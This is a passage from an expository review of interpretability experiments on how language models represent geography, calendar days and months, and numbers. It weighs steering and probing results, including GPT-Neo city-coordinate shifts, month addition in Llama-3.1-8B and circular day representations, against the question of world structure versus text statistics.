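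American states are a better test of whether the vector represents "capital" or "best-known city", because many state capitals are not the state's best-known city. When Merullo and colleagues applied the vector from Poland to states, the typical rank of the state capital improved from about 17th to 4th, and the vector had no effect in only about 20 per cent of cases. This favours "capital", but they scored only the capitals, so for Florida, Miami might have risen as much as Tallahassee.

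### Moving cities on the model's map

Gurnee and Tegmark had shown that a probe can recover coordinates from a model's states. In *More than Correlation*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) tested whether changing those coordinates affects what a model writes. They had GPT-Neo, a 1.3-billion-parameter model, complete sentences stating which country a city is in. At layer 12 of 24, they changed the state for the city's name in 80 small steps to move a probe's estimate of the city's location towards or away from the true coordinates. The rest of the network then ran as usual.

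| Change in the model's answers | Towards the true location | Away from it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct country ranked first (percentage points) | +0.18 | −49.6 |
| Correct country in the top five (percentage points) | +0.35 | −69.8 |
| Model's raw score for the correct country | +0.012 | −9.25 |

More accurate coordinates produced statistically reliable gains, but they corrected only about 2 answers in 1,000. The harmful shift cut accuracy by 49.6 points to near zero, so the unaltered model must have been right only about half the time. Most of its errors therefore probably had some cause other than a misplaced city. Chen and colleagues suggest that better coordinates had little to add because the model was already close to its best, but it still had many errors left to correct.

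The large losses are also hard to interpret. A shift towards the true location can stop when the probe's estimate is right, but a shift away has no such limit and may push the state far outside its normal range. The network might then fail because the state is damaged, not because the city's encoded location is wrong. A random shift of equal size would help distinguish these explanations, but Chen and colleagues report a random control only for another experiment, in which they trained a separate classifier to name the country from the model's last layer. Random noise did not change that classifier's accuracy.

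In a more specific test with the classifier, moving Tokyo's state towards the coordinates of Buenos Aires raised the scores for Argentina and Brazil and lowered those for Japan, China and South Korea, though not by enough to change the answer. Damage to the state alone would not be expected to favour South America. The result shows that a change in location reaches GPT-Neo's last layer, but because the classifier was not part of the model, it does not show that the model uses the change to choose words.

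Each sentence named only one city, so the model never had to compare two. The results are evidence that the position of a single internal state along certain directions matters, but not that the model responds to distances between cities. Chen and colleagues also didn't test any explanation other than coordinates. Shifting the state away from Tokyo's true location may also weaken its association with "Japan", and that association is enough to complete the sentence. Williams objects that they scored GPT-Neo on true answers, although it had learned only to predict text. This objection matters less here than it does for questions about Australia's capital, because the correct country is usually also the most probable word.

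### Circles that do not turn

Engels and colleagues also studied two models that can do some calendar arithmetic. Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of the 49 questions about days and 125 of the 144 about months, and Llama 3 8B correctly answered 29 and 143. For each layer, they found the plane in which the days or months formed a circle. They moved the state for one day to another day's position on the circle and set everything outside the plane to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole state.

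The circle therefore contains most of the information later layers need to identify the day or month in the question. Engels and colleagues went further and called such circles the fundamental unit of computation in these tasks. A model that worked this way might calculate two days after Monday by moving two-sevenths of the way around the circle from Monday.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found a different mechanism in the related model Llama-3.1-8B. When asked which month comes six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, as it would in ordinary arithmetic, and then converts 14 into February.

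They could distinguish ordinary addition from rotation because a circle of twelve months has no separate place for 14. They took the part of the model's state that holds the result of the months question and copied it into an ordinary addition problem. If the model had gone round the circle, the copied state should have represented February, the second month. The model tended to print 14, or sometimes 114. Across all the months questions, it printed the predicted sum, with or without the extra 100, in over 60 per cent of cases, and never printed a month. Copying in the other direction, from 6 + 8 to a months question, tended to produce "February".

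Much of the addition takes place in 28 neurons at layer 18, about 0.2 per cent of that layer. Switching them off lowered accuracy on ordinary sums from 95 to 24 per cent. At the position where the model gives its answer, a circle for the resulting month did not reliably appear until layers 22 to 25, after the model had done the sum.

This experiment compares rival structures, but both are internal mechanisms for the same task, and neither is a text statistic. It also shows that a structure that closely matches the world can contribute less than it seems to. The circle matches the calendar, and the model can use it to identify the month in the question, but the model does not add by moving around it. Feucht and colleagues studied only one model and only questions that count forwards, so the circle may contribute more in other tasks.

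*Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested whether the positions between two days are meaningful in a model's circular representation of the week. Engels and colleagues had found that "very early on Monday" lies slightly towards Sunday on the circle, as if the circle also recorded the time of day. Gupta and colleagues found similar shifts in Llama-3.1-8B, but clock times produced shifts of at most about 6 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases about the weather, such as "very rainy", produced shifts of similar size to those for clock times.

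The model then predicted the hour in sentences that stop just before it, such as one about a train that leaves on Wednesday at around some time. Moving the state for "Wednesday" halfway to a neighbouring day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. A shift of the same size in a direction outside the circle, taken from the difference between early and late times, moved the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. A random shift of that size had almost no effect. These matched controls make the result much easier to interpret than the losses in GPT-Neo.

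When a sentence left the day uncertain, by saying that a flight usually leaves on Monday and sometimes on Tuesday, the model's state moved towards the centre of the circle of days instead of along the arc between the two. When Gupta and colleagues moved states round the circle in equal steps at layer 2, the output hardly changed near each day and changed quickly in between. At layer 28, close to the output, the change was smoother. The group thinks this explains why Wurgaft and colleagues, who intervened at a late layer, had earlier found smooth changes.

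The results suggest that the model treats the days more like seven separate labels than like points on a continuous scale. It is sensitive to which day a state represents, but there is little evidence that it uses distances round the circle. This is compatible with the circle's origin, since co-occurrence statistics can produce a circle whether or not the model uses it. Days may be unusually easy to treat as labels because there are only seven of them, and Gupta and colleagues leave continuous subjects such as colour for later work.

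### Counting along a curve

The evidence that models use relations is stronger for counting. Karkada and colleagues describe 2025 work by Gurnee and others in which language models represent years and number lines along rippled curves, and use the curve's shape to go up or down by one. A model that goes from its state for 7 to its state for 8 in this way is sensitive to a relation between neighbouring states, not only to each state separately.

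However, counting is a poor subject for comparing the world with text, because number words usually appear in text in the same order as the numbers themselves. A shift that improved the match with one order would generally improve the match with the other too.

### Florida as a test case

None of these experiments, including those from 2026, directly compares the world's structure with a text statistic as Williams proposed. Capitals still look like a good subject for this comparison, because earlier work on static word embeddings already separated the two relations. In *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013), applying the difference between "France" and "Paris" to "Florida" gave "Tallahassee". The difference between "Miami" and "Florida" matched Baltimore with Maryland and Dallas with Texas, and neither city is a state capital.

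An experimenter could construct one shift that links states to their capitals and another that links them to their most-mentioned cities, then apply each to the same layer of a language model and compare how its predictions change. Random shifts of the same size would show how much of any harm to the predictions came from disruption alone.

Those embeddings learned from co-occurrence and gave the correct capital of Florida, so a critic could argue that a text statistic richer than the most-mentioned city explains the language model's answer. Ruling that out would require finding states or countries for which the embeddings give the wrong capital and the language model gives the right one.
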